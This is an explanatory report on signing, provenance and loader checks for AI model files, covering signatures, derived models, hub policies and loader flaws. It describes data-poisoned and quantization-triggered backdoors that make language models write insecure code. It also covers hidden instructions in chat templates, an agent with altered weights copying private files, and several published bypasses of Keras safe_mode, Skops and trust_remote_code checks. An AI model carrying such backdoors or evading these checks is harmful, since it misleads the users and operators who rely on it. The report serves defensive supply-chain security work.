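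Chat templates are a milder case. Most are written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops, and the loader runs the template to assemble the text the model receives. A properly sandboxed template cannot open files or start programs, but it can still add a hidden instruction to every conversation.

GGUF files often include the chat template, along with the tokenizer, the architecture name and the weights. llama.cpp has its own code for each architecture it supports, so a GGUF file does not need to include any Python code. But the file still contains more than numbers, and a kernel rule that separates code from data would be hard to apply to it.

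### Files that run no code

A file that contains only weights can still determine what a computer does. Suppose a bank uses one model to detect fraudulent payments and another to assess loan applications, and both have the same architecture. The same loader runs both models with the same instructions, and only their weights differ. If an attacker replaces the loan model's weights with ones trained to approve certain applicants, the bank's decisions change even though every program on the machine is genuine and properly signed.

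The operating system has little chance of detecting a malicious model. Digregorio and colleagues (2026) built a tool that monitors the requests a framework makes to the operating system while it loads and runs a model. The tool raises an alarm if the framework does something unexpected for that stage, such as starting another program. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks they tried and raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

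The tool works so well because ordinary models make a narrow and predictable set of requests. The altered loan model would make those same requests, so the tool would not detect it. Digregorio and colleagues focused on attacks against the computer and deliberately excluded attacks on a model's predictions.

The consequences are more direct when a model works as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes. The weights then determine which commands the computer runs. Linux's script settings could help, since a cooperating interpreter would refuse commands that arrive as text, but they would also block most of what people use agents for, such as writing and running a short script. With the settings off, an agent with altered weights could copy a company's private files to an outside server using only standard, signed file-copying and networking tools.

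## What a signature on a model vouches for

A signature check would catch the bank's swapped loan model, because the attacker's weights have a different digest from the ones the developer signed. It would not catch a loan model that its own developer had trained badly or trained to cheat, because nobody would have changed the files after the developer signed them.

### Three separate claims

Someone who trusts a downloaded model may believe any of these things about it:

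- **Integrity:** the bytes are the same ones that somebody signed.
- **Origin:** the signer is a particular named party, who approved those bytes.
- **Safety:** the model will behave acceptably in use.

A signature supports the first two claims, provided the user has specified the right name. Maruseac and colleagues promise no more than this for the OMS format. The guarantee does not cover anything that happened before signing, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and recommends a second signed statement at publication. If developers sign only at publication, an insider could alter the weights beforehand, and the signature would cover the altered version.

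CoSAI also concedes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But a developer can sign a statement about the model, such as its score on a named test. CoSAI gives the general form as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the statement, but not that the statement is true. Users have to decide whose statements to believe before they check any signature, and can stop believing a signer whose statement turns out to be false.

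### A signed model with poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker slips a small number of malicious examples into a model's training data. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim as making the model misbehave on particular inputs, such as those that contain a trigger word.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on public web pages, and an attacker has planted some pages that pair the name of a certain software library with insecure code. The finished assistant writes good code except when a user mentions that library. The company's tests never mention it, so the company finds nothing wrong and signs the model.

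A user then downloads the assistant and runs the verifying program. The check correctly passes, because the company made and approved these files, but the files are unsafe. A signed test score wouldn't have helped, because the company would have truthfully reported a good score.

The same thing can happen when the signer is the attacker. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, gives the example of xz, a compression tool widely used on Linux. A maintainer trusted to prepare its releases added a backdoor while packing the release archive. A signature from that maintainer would still have been genuine.

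The signature becomes useful once somebody discovers the problem. Users can compare digests to check whether they have the affected model, and they know which company to ask about it. CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. That is hard to accept, because a valid signature on a poisoned model is good evidence that the company released it.

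### Whether a published digest is enough

A common objection to model signing is that developers could publish a digest instead. Some already do this in effect. The French company Mistral has released models by posting a magnet link, a short line of text for a file-sharing program. The link contains a digest, which the program uses to check each piece of the model as it arrives and discard any that have been altered, so the pieces can come from strangers.

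Checking a model against a stored digest works well for a single release. If the user copied the link from the developer's real account, a signature would add very little that day. Nesbitt often hears the same objection about ordinary software, and he admits that a signature has almost no visible benefit when nothing has gone wrong. But he replies that a stored digest shows only that the bytes haven't changed since the user recorded it, and "can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes".

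A signature helps users check that a model's bytes are the ones the developer meant to publish. A bare digest is only as trustworthy as the place where it appeared, and an attacker who takes over the developer's social media account for an hour can post a different link. If users already know the developer's signing identity and require it, the attacker also needs the signing key or login. The advantage grows with each release, because users who know the identity can check every later model from that developer, on any site, without finding a trustworthy copy of each new digest.

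An ordinary signature is no better than a digest at showing that a model's bytes are the ones an honest and careful process would have produced, and the poisoned coding assistant passes both checks.

### Compressing, adapting and merging a signed model

Most problems with model signatures come from derived models. People often modify AI models, whereas ordinary users seldom modify a program before they run it.

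Consider a company that publishes a base model with 7 billion weights and signs it. Three other parties then build on it:

1. A volunteer compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, so that it shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4.
2. A law firm fine-tunes the compressed copy (trains it further for a particular task) with an adapter. This is a small separate file of adjustments that the loader applies to the model's weights. Training the adapter leaves the compressed copy itself unchanged.
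3. A hobbyist expands the compressed weights to two bytes each again, adds the adapter's adjustments to them, and averages the result with the weights of another model that has the same architecture. This is called merging.

| Result | Earlier signatures that still verify | Who could sign it | What the signer can truthfully attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | None | The volunteer | "I made this from the base model with this digest, using this program and these settings." |
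| Adapter with the 4-bit copy | The volunteer's, on the 4-bit copy only | The law firm, for the adapter | "We trained this adapter on our documents, for the copy with this digest." |
| Merged model | None | The hobbyist | "I combined these files, with these digests, by this recipe." |

When a volunteer compresses a company's model, the company's signature no longer verifies, even though the volunteer did nothing wrong. A user who checks the compressed copy against that signature gets the same mismatch as if an attacker had altered the weights. The volunteer therefore has to sign the new file, and users have to decide whether they trust the volunteer.

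They may not need to trust the volunteer much. If the compression program always produces the same output from the same input, anyone can repeat the step and compare digests. The company could do this itself and then sign the compressed copy, or publish its own 4-bit version from the start.

With the adapter, the user has two files and two valid signatures, but the volunteer never approved the combination. The law firm can approve it by including the digest of the compressed copy in its signed statement. This matters for more than security, because a serving program has to load an adapter with the exact base it was trained on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that another version of the base gives undefined behaviour. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 40 random public adapters from each of two model families against one assumed base per family, and only 6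 of the 80 passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66 percent belonged to a different base, and another 18 percent made almost no change to the model. Many of the mismatched adapters would work properly with their intended base, so the result reflects the danger of careless pairing more than the quality of the adapters. A signed digest of the intended base would let a loader detect a wrong pairing automatically.

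The merged model is the hardest to vouch for. The hobbyist knows how it was merged but has no first-hand knowledge of how the company trained the base, what documents the law firm used, or where the other model came from. CoSAI proposes signature chaining, in which the hobbyist verifies the signatures on all the inputs and includes that information in a new signed statement, so that a user can follow the links back to the company. If the other model has no signature, the user can't trace that part of the merge any further back.

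### How many models are derived

Nobody knows exactly what share of the models on Hugging Face are derived from other models, because uploaders decide whether to name a parent model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 percent of models named one, when the site had about 1.5 million models. The true share of derived models must be higher than the declared share.

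*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared family trees among 1.86 million models and counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from it, 13 were compressed copies and 5 were fine-tunes. A few families were nearly 40 generations deep. A parent's description is on average about twice as long as its child's. Chains of signed statements would have to come from the same people who now write these short descriptions.

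The mix of derived models depends heavily on how they are counted. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same July 2025 data but counts only links from text-generating parents. It reports 22,928 links to fine-tunes, 11,594 to merges, 10,487 to compressed copies and only 97 to adapters. A merge can account for several links because it has several parents. By contrast, in *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, 70 percent of the 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family are adapters, 21 percent are other fine-tunes and 7 percent are compressed copies.

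In newer figures for the largest model families, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. By August there were 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's own count for Qwen is above 300,000.

Counting models exaggerates the problem in one respect, because about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the most popular models by downloads. In 2025, compressed models made up 12.2 percent of these downloads, up from 1.1 percent in 2023. Models fine-tuned with adapters and similar methods made up 8.8 percent, and merged models 1.3 percent. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models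 (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models less than a year old.

This concentration helps a protective rule, because a user who accepts signatures from the main developers and a few well-known repackagers can cover a large part of what people download. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) also found that about 90 percent of the 109,211 models it examined descended from 161 base models, so signatures from a modest number of developers could anchor most of the chains.

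A binding rule would be much harder to apply at this volume. About 200 new models derived from Qwen alone appear each day, many from individuals, and the authority that approves signers would have to judge their makers, accept them all or refuse them all.

### Models that change when compressed

Research on compression has shown how the model at the end of a signed chain can be malicious even when the chain is complete and every statement in it is true.

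Compression rounds a model's weights, so different weights can end up the same. If the nearest available value is 0.6, both 0.58 and 0.62 become 0.6. Many full-size models can therefore compress to the same model, and some may behave differently from it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after an ordinary user compresses it.

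One experiment measured how often models wrote code without certain security flaws. It tested three common compression methods, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Model | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |

At full precision, both altered models looked safer than the originals and scored roughly the same on general tests of knowledge and programming, so a user comparing models might have preferred them.

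Those compression methods are simple ones that users often apply themselves. *Mind the Gap* extended the result to the more complex methods common in GGUF files. Across three models and nine GGUF variants, full-precision and compressed behaviour differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker chose, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

Suppose an attacker publishes the altered StarCoder model and signs it under their own name. A careful laboratory tests the model at full precision and signs a statement that 82.6 percent of the code it wrote was secure. A volunteer then compresses the model and signs a statement listing the program and settings used. The attacker's signature is genuine and both statements are true, but a user who traces the compressed copy back to the test result will still be badly misled about how secure that copy's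 code is.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) identifies the same gap in vetting, which is that organisations test models at full precision and users then compress them on their own hardware. Researchers are also working on ways to repair affected models, such as the method in *ReQOR* (2026). A signed claim about a model's behaviour should apply only to the exact file that was tested, identified by its digest. Somebody has to repeat the tests on the compressed copy, and a policy that lets derived models inherit their parent's test results is unsafe.

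### Signed records of each step

The main proposal for making signatures more informative is to sign a record of every step in making a model. CoSAI calls these records provenance claims, and they state that a named party made a model by a given process from given inputs. CoSAI treats them as the third stage of adoption, after plain signatures on files and chains of signatures between related models. The OMS project had not yet added support for them when CoSAI published its paper in September 2025.

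Ordinary software already has such records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for how a developer builds a program and defines a standard format for recording the build. The in-toto project, whose statement format OMS uses, covers the whole sequence of steps. Nesbitt explains that the owner of a software project signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and what each may take from the step before. Whoever performs a step signs the digests of its inputs and outputs, and the user's software checks that the records form an unbroken chain that follows the plan.

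A build plan that required the release archive to match the public source code would have exposed the xz backdoor, because the archive contained files that the source did not. To guard against a compromised build server, the plan can also require two independent parties to build the program and get identical results. That safeguard applies only partly to AI models. Compressing a model twice takes little compute, but training a large one twice is extremely expensive, and two training runs seldom produce identical weights.

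Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, relies on special hardware instead of repetition. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A monitoring program computes digests of everything that goes into a step, such as a dataset and a base model, and checks them against earlier records.
2. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program's memory even from the operator of the machine. The hardware also produces evidence of which software is running there.
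3. When the step ends, the monitoring program writes a record of the inputs, outputs, software and settings, and signs it with a key from the protected environment.
4. The record includes the digests of the records for earlier steps, which links them into a chain.
5. A transparency log stores the record. Anyone who wants to check the model can trace the chain back as far as their policy requires.

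With Atlas, a user no longer has to take the training company's word for what it ran. The prototype added less than 8 percent to training time when fine-tuning two fairly small language models. It is not yet ready for the largest models. Its protected environment ran on the main processor, whereas large models train on thousands of specialised chips, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave coordination between many protected machines to future work.

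Atlas also assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws, that participants protect their keys, and that the people who run the log and check the records are honest. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines or attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use. It needs records from everyone in the chain, and the hobbyist with an unsigned ingredient can't supply them.

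The largest assumption is that the data was sound when it was collected. If a contractor secretly changes a dataset between two recorded steps, the digests won't match and Atlas will detect the change. But the pages that poisoned the coding assistant were already malicious when the company collected them, so the digests would match and every record of its training would be accurate. Anyone who later found the planted pages could use the records to look for other models trained on the same dataset.

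Finding training data that an attacker wrote would usually require access to the dataset, which developers increasingly withhold. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. Atlas allows for this by letting developers control who sees their data. An outsider could then confirm that a company trained its assistant on exactly the dataset in the record, but have no way of learning that an attacker wrote some of it.

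## Whether loader libraries can refuse unsigned models

Signed files and records protect users only if some program checks them before the model runs. The loader is a natural place for that check because it is the last program to read the files and, unlike the operating system's kernel, has to identify them as a model. But there are many loaders, most of them open source, and no single organisation controls them all.

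### The main loaders and what they check

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and training models, and its *torch.load* function reads saved models from disk. Hugging Face's Transformers and Diffusers libraries add ready-made code for particular architectures to PyTorch, mainly text models in Transformers and image, video and audio models in Diffusers. Companies that serve models to many users often run the inference servers vLLM or SGLang, while people who run models at home tend to use llama.cpp or Ollama. ONNX Runtime loads models in the ONNX format, which describes a model as a series of standard operations.

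Google (2023) was working to have frameworks sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them. Eighteen months later, Google (2025) still described this as what would happen in "an ideal world". Sigstore designed its signing library so that PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's own framework, could call it directly.

No widely used loader appears to require a signature by default, though this is hard to confirm because there are so many loaders and they change quickly. Companies that sign their models, such as IBM and NVIDIA, direct users to a separate program to verify the signatures.

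Some tools check digests instead of signatures. SGLang has an option, off by default, that checks a model's files against a list of digests. Unless the operator supplies another list, it uses the one in the model's own Hugging Face repository. Hugging Face offers a command that compares files on the user's disk with the digests on the hub. Both can catch a damaged download or a file altered on the user's machine, but not a model that an attacker has replaced on the hub.

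Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for applications that use its Llama models, also has a command for checking downloads. Llama Stack's *Add a verify-download command to llama CLI* explains that the check is separate from the download because checking a model with 405 billion weights takes several minutes. The command uses MD5, an old digest method for which attackers can construct two different files with the same digest. According to a comment in the code, the check is not for security.

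### How a loader could check signatures

Suppose Transformers had a signature check and a user asked it to load IBM's Granite. The check could work like this:

1. The loader settles on one exact version of the repository and lists every file it will need, including the configuration, the chat template and any Python code.
2. It verifies the signature and the digests as a separate verifying program would, accepting only the signers the user has named for this model.
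3. If everything matches, it reads the configuration and loads the weights, using only the files it has just checked. Otherwise it stops with an error.

The loader must not read the configuration before step 3, because a malicious configuration can do harm as soon as the loader reads it and acts on its contents.

The check must also cover every way of loading a model. SGLang's documentation lists 16 settings for the format or source of the weights, including several file formats, online storage, and random numbers for testing. A check added only to the code for safetensors files would miss most of the others.

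One shortcut would be to put the signature check in software that many loaders share. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, Transformers, Diffusers, vLLM and Apple's MLX framework all depend on the same Python library to fetch and store files from the hub, so a check there would cover all four. It would miss llama.cpp, which is written in C++ and only follows the same storage layout, and any model that a user loads from an ordinary folder. These gaps are a good reason to follow CoSAI's advice and verify immediately before loading.

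**Whose signature to accept** is a harder choice for a loader than for an iPhone, because no company plays Apple's role for models. The loader's developers could supply a list of well-known publishers, but they would have to decide who belongs on it. Or they could copy Android's approach to updates. The loader would record who signed a model when the user first loaded it, and refuse later versions signed by anyone else. This wouldn't protect the first download, but it would stop an attacker who later took over the publisher's hub account, unless the attacker could also sign as the publisher.

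Unsigned models are the main practical obstacle. If a loader immediately refused all of them, many users would turn the rule off or change loaders. Its developers could start with warnings, as Microsoft did with its driver policy, and then refuse unsigned files only from publishers who normally sign. That would still stop an attacker who deletes *model.sig* from a signed release.

**Models assembled in memory** have no files to check. A researcher may have just trained a model or merged two others without saving the result. The loader would have to exempt such models, much as a Mac lets people run programs they built themselves.

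Inference servers can also receive weights from another program. SGLang can start with placeholder weights and wait for a separate process to deliver the real ones. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a way to restart SGLang in under a second by having a background program keep the weights in GPU memory. Before using them, SGLang checks that the model and compression settings match, and otherwise loads the model from disk. This check prevents accidental mix-ups, but an attacker's weights could pass it by having the same settings.

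The server could hash the weights in memory, but the result might not match the signed manifest because some compression methods rearrange the weights after loading. This is also why LMSYS supports only a few methods so far. It would be simpler for the background program to verify the files when it first reads them, and for the server to accept weights only from that program.

### PyTorch's weights-only default

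Because loaders rarely check signatures, the nearest evidence comes from loader rules that restrict what a model file may do. PyTorch saves models with pickle, so a malicious file can run commands on the user's machine. With the *weights_only* setting, *torch.load* accepts only blocks of numbers and a few simple types of value, and refuses anything that would import other code.

For years, PyTorch left this setting off unless a programmer turned it on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) describes how vLLM called *torch.load* without turning it on, so a malicious model from Hugging Face could run code on the server. The servers' operators had not chosen this risk, which came from the default in a library that most of them never called directly.

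vLLM's developers then turned the setting on, but GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) reports that this did not solve the problem. PyTorch's restricted mode had a flaw of its own, and servers stayed vulnerable until they moved to PyTorch 2.6.0.

The same version of PyTorch made restricted loading the default. This broke programs that loaded files containing whole model objects or other unapproved types of data. Their users could approve the types a file needed, or set *weights_only* to False if they trusted its source. The second option takes a short code change and removes the protection for the whole file.

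PyTorch's developers imposed a stricter rule on a very large number of users without stopping anyone who needed the old behaviour. A signature rule could be introduced the same way, but users would find it harder to satisfy. Someone with an old PyTorch file can load it once and save it again in an acceptable form, but only the publisher can add the publisher's signature. The user could sign a local copy, which would protect it from later tampering but would not verify where it came from.

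### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues examined whether loaders advertised as safe are safe. They compared the documentation of five frameworks and five hubs, then chose two libraries advertised as loading complete models safely, Keras and Skops. Keras's *safe_mode* setting, on by default, blocks Python code stored in a model's custom layers. Skops, a Hugging Face library for models made with the scikit-learn framework, requires users to approve unfamiliar types of object before loading. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format, to avoid the dangers of pickle.

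The researchers studied the source code by hand and found six previously unknown flaws. Each let an attacker's model file run arbitrary commands during loading.

| Library | How a malicious file got past the protection |
|---|---|
| Keras | It named a standard Python function for running commands as if it were a layer of the model. |
| Keras | It used Keras's own internal functions to switch safe mode off and then run unrestricted code. |
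| Keras | It used the older HDF5 format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting. |
| Skops | It presented a harmless type for approval, then used an unchecked field to reach dangerous Python functions. |
| Skops | It gave a harmless module name, which Skops checked but then ignored when choosing which function to run. |
| Skops | It was really a pickle file, which Skops loaded without restrictions when generating a description of the model. |

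The developers fixed all six. Google's security team at first declined to act on the HDF5 flaw, saying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed it.

A signature check is simpler than safe mode because it compares a name and some digests, without having to predict what a file might do. Two of the Keras flaws are still relevant to signature checks. A file that can run code before the check finishes may be able to turn the check off, and a check that skips an old format does not stop an attacker who uses that format.

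Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short programs that loaded someone else's model.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras *safe_mode* | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
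| PyTorch *weights_only* | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and professional contacts, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Still, respondents felt more reassured by the setting with "safe" in its name, the one Google's security team would not vouch for. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them. When the researchers uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, it labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

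A loader that displayed "signature valid" could falsely reassure users in the same way, for example about the poisoned coding assistant. It would be better to display the signer's name and let users decide how much to trust that signer.

New protections also take a long time to reach users. Digregorio and colleagues found that after a Keras version with important security fixes came out, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

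### Consent to remote code in Transformers and Diffusers

Transformers and Diffusers are supposed to refuse to run Python files from a publisher's repository unless the user sets *trust_remote_code* to True. This check is similar in form to a signature rule, since the loader must accept or reject something from a publisher before using it. In 2026 researchers reported several ways around the check.

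Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced the problem in Diffusers to a gap between two stages of loading. A download function read the configuration, looked for custom code, and stopped if the user had not consented. A later function went through the downloaded files again and ran any custom code it found, without repeating the check. An attacker therefore only needed code that the first function would miss:

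- If the user had not named any custom code, the later function turned Python's empty value, None, into a file name and looked for *None.py*. The download function never looked for that file, so an attacker could simply add it to the repository.
- The download function fetched the configuration first and the other files in a second request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two, a window of about 0.3 seconds, could pass the check with a harmless version and deliver a malicious one. By switching a popular repository back and forth, the attacker could catch some fraction of its users.
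- If the user loaded a model from a folder on their own machine, the download function never ran, so there was no check at all.

Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the place where the library loads the code.

Transformers had different flaws with similar results. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a configuration setting that could point to another Hugging Face repository. Transformers downloaded and ran code from that repository, even if the user had refused remote code, until version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. In OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the configuration file for LightGlue, an image-matching model, could override the user's choice about remote code.

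In a third, milder flaw, Transformers saved one kind of Python file to disk before asking for consent, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Transformers did not run the file without permission, but the file stayed on disk even if the user declined, and loading a trusted model later might run it. As of 1 September 2026, there was no fix.

Checking a model's signature before the loader read its configuration would have prevented many of these attacks. If a user accepted only IBM's signature for a model, the loader would reject a repository signed by an attacker. The check would also have stopped the 0.3-second switch, because the new files would not match the signed digests. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could likewise fetch newer code than the version a user had approved and run it after only printing a warning. The user's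 consent applied to the repository, whose contents can change, rather than to particular bytes, as a signature does.

But a signature check in Diffusers' old download function would have had the same gaps as the consent check, and it would not have checked models in a local folder.

A check may also cover only some of a model's files, as a flaw in vLLM shows. vLLM lets operators fix a model to a version they have reviewed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2301* (2026) records that before vLLM 0.22.0, the server could still take some code, weights and other files from an unreviewed version. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* gives the example of Kimi-Audio, a model that processes sound. vLLM loaded its main weights from the reviewed version but could load its audio component's weights from the newest version. If a signature check had the same gap, it would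 verify the main weights and let an attacker replace the other files. To avoid this, developers would have to make every part of the loader take its files from one verified list.

### The cost of checking during loading

A loader has to hash the entire model to check its signature, which can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that does the hashing on the GPU. Some newer computers copy files straight from storage to the GPU, and a conventional signature check would force the data through the main processor's memory first. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. It builds a tree of digests, much as fs-verity does, but hashes many blocks at the same time. It then compares the final digest with the one the developer signed.

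PyTorch scatters a model's layers around the GPU's memory, which makes them hard to hash together. Copying them into one continuous block would double the memory the model needs. Gan and Ghodsi's best method leaves the layers where they are and uses a table of their locations. For GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights, this method needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for copying.

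This was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and digest method. Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds.

The comparison somewhat overstates Sentry's advantage, because the slower method hashed the file sequentially on just one of the main processor's many cores. Sigstore's *model-transparency* reports verifying a 14-gigabyte model with its own tool in only 1.8 seconds, though on unspecified hardware. Kliukovkin's result for hashing during a download also suggests that a well-designed check adds little time. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave signature checks out of loaders, at least for models of moderate size.

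The largest model in Sentry's tests was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards. Sentry works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the test machine used a compatibility mode that still passed data through the main processor's memory. Sentry hashes the weights after the loader has read the file, so a malicious pickle file could already have run its commands by then. Sentry is therefore better suited to formats such as safetensors, and the loader would still need to check the configuration and other files separately.

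### Editing or replacing the loader

Users can easily remove a signature check by editing or replacing their loader, so adding one may seem pointless.

The objection fails for a rule meant to protect the user, because the attacker who supplies the file can't switch off the check. The same is true of Gatekeeper. Gan and Ghodsi assume this kind of attacker and a user who runs the check honestly. PyTorch's weights-only default protects users for the same reason, though a flaw like those in Keras would undermine it.

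Users often don't choose their loader's settings, which is a more serious problem for protective rules. vLLM's developers decided how it called *torch.load*, and the developers of any application could likewise switch off signature checks to avoid complaints about models that won't load. Their users would lose the protection without knowing it. A loader could reduce this risk by reading its rule from a file that only the machine's administrator can change, and by not letting applications relax it.

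The objection holds for a user who wants to run an unsigned model. Even if every major project agreed to refuse unsigned models, the user could get around them all with a single modified copy of a loader. A loader's check can help enforce a rule only on a machine where something else controls which loaders may run, as in the hospital scanner.

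## Whether model hubs can refuse unsigned uploads

Users can edit a loader to remove its signature check, but a check on uploads to Hugging Face would run on Hugging Face's own servers, where the company decides what to accept. A hub therefore meets Anderson's first two conditions fairly easily on its own site: every upload passes through it, and uploaders can't remove its checks. But a hub controls only what it publishes, so people can still load models they got elsewhere.

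### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication and puts a "Signed" badge on the model's page. The badge appears on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. That signature shows that NVIDIA published the files but doesn't show whether Meta approved them.

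To check a model, the user downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OMS verification program. NVIDIA's instructions tell the user to download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could supply altered weights, a new signature and their own certificate, and the program would report success. Users who saved the certificate earlier, or who compare it with a copy from another source, would notice the switch.

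IBM's signatures on its Granite models don't have this weakness, because the user checks for an account at IBM's login service, which no hub controls. But IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub does the signing:

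1. The author uploads a model with the usual tools.
2. Kaggle vouches for the author to Sigstore with a token that names the author's Kaggle account.
3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account. Kaggle signs the model and stores the signature next to it.
4. Sigstore's transparency log records the signature, and Kaggle verifies it and displays the result.

The Kaggle prototype shows that a hub can sign uploads without asking authors to learn anything new. Access rules determine who can sign for an organisation, and users can download the signature and check it themselves. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, so it is weaker evidence of what Kaggle does routinely.

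### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face lets authors sign commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a repository, but it also accepts unsigned ones. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that authors create a key pair with GPG, an encryption program, and add the public key to their account. Hugging Face then marks their signed commits "Verified" if the signature matches, or "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. It shows no status for unsigned commits.

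A signed commit covers one set of changes rather than a complete list of files, as an OMS signature does. A repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits, so a "Verified" badge on the latest change doesn't mean the author signed the weights.

Outsiders also can't fully check the badge. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys, and Hugging Face replied that it had no such feature. Some authors publish their keys elsewhere, but users generally have to trust Hugging Face's own check.

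Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* recommends signed commits as a defence against someone who steals an author's upload credentials. The thief can upload a change but can't sign it with the author's key. This protection depends on users noticing a missing badge. It also fails if the thief can open the account's settings and add their own key.

In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026), which lets a company's automated build system prove its identity when it uploads a model. The company no longer has to store a password-like token that somebody could steal. The software registries npm and PyPI already had this kind of login. On those registries, the same identity can also go into an attestation, a signed statement of which build system produced a package. Hugging Face's announcement doesn't mention an equivalent.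 With trusted publishing, Hugging Face can tell where an upload came from, but the person who downloads the model gets nothing to verify.

As of December 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have adopted signing for whole models. In August, its *Hub documentation* listed commit signatures and malware scanning as security features, but not model signatures. A developer can upload a *model.sig* file with a model, and Hugging Face will store it like any other file, but nothing in the documentation suggests that it checks the file or would reject an upload without one.

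### Evidence from software registries

Hubs for ordinary software, usually called registries, have much more experience with signing rules. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether these rules work. It compares Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages), Docker Hub (containers, which bundle programs with everything they need to run) and Hugging Face.

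The researchers couldn't assign developers to registries at random, so they used a quasi-experiment. The registries' existing policies served as the treatments, and the researchers compared how often developers signed under each. They also looked for changes in daily signing rates within six months of events such as a new policy or a famous cyberattack. The data ran from 2015 to 2023 and covered packages with at least five versions.

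| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, with no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Users signed about 1,240 of the roughly 2.02 million commits made on Hugging Face in 2023, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signed commits as verified.

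Signing rates changed after registries changed their policies. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged it. On Docker Hub, signing rose from early 2020, after the registry made information about each container more prominent. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts but had little visible effect on signing there. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest ever on a software supplier, didn't noticeably change signing at any of the four registries.

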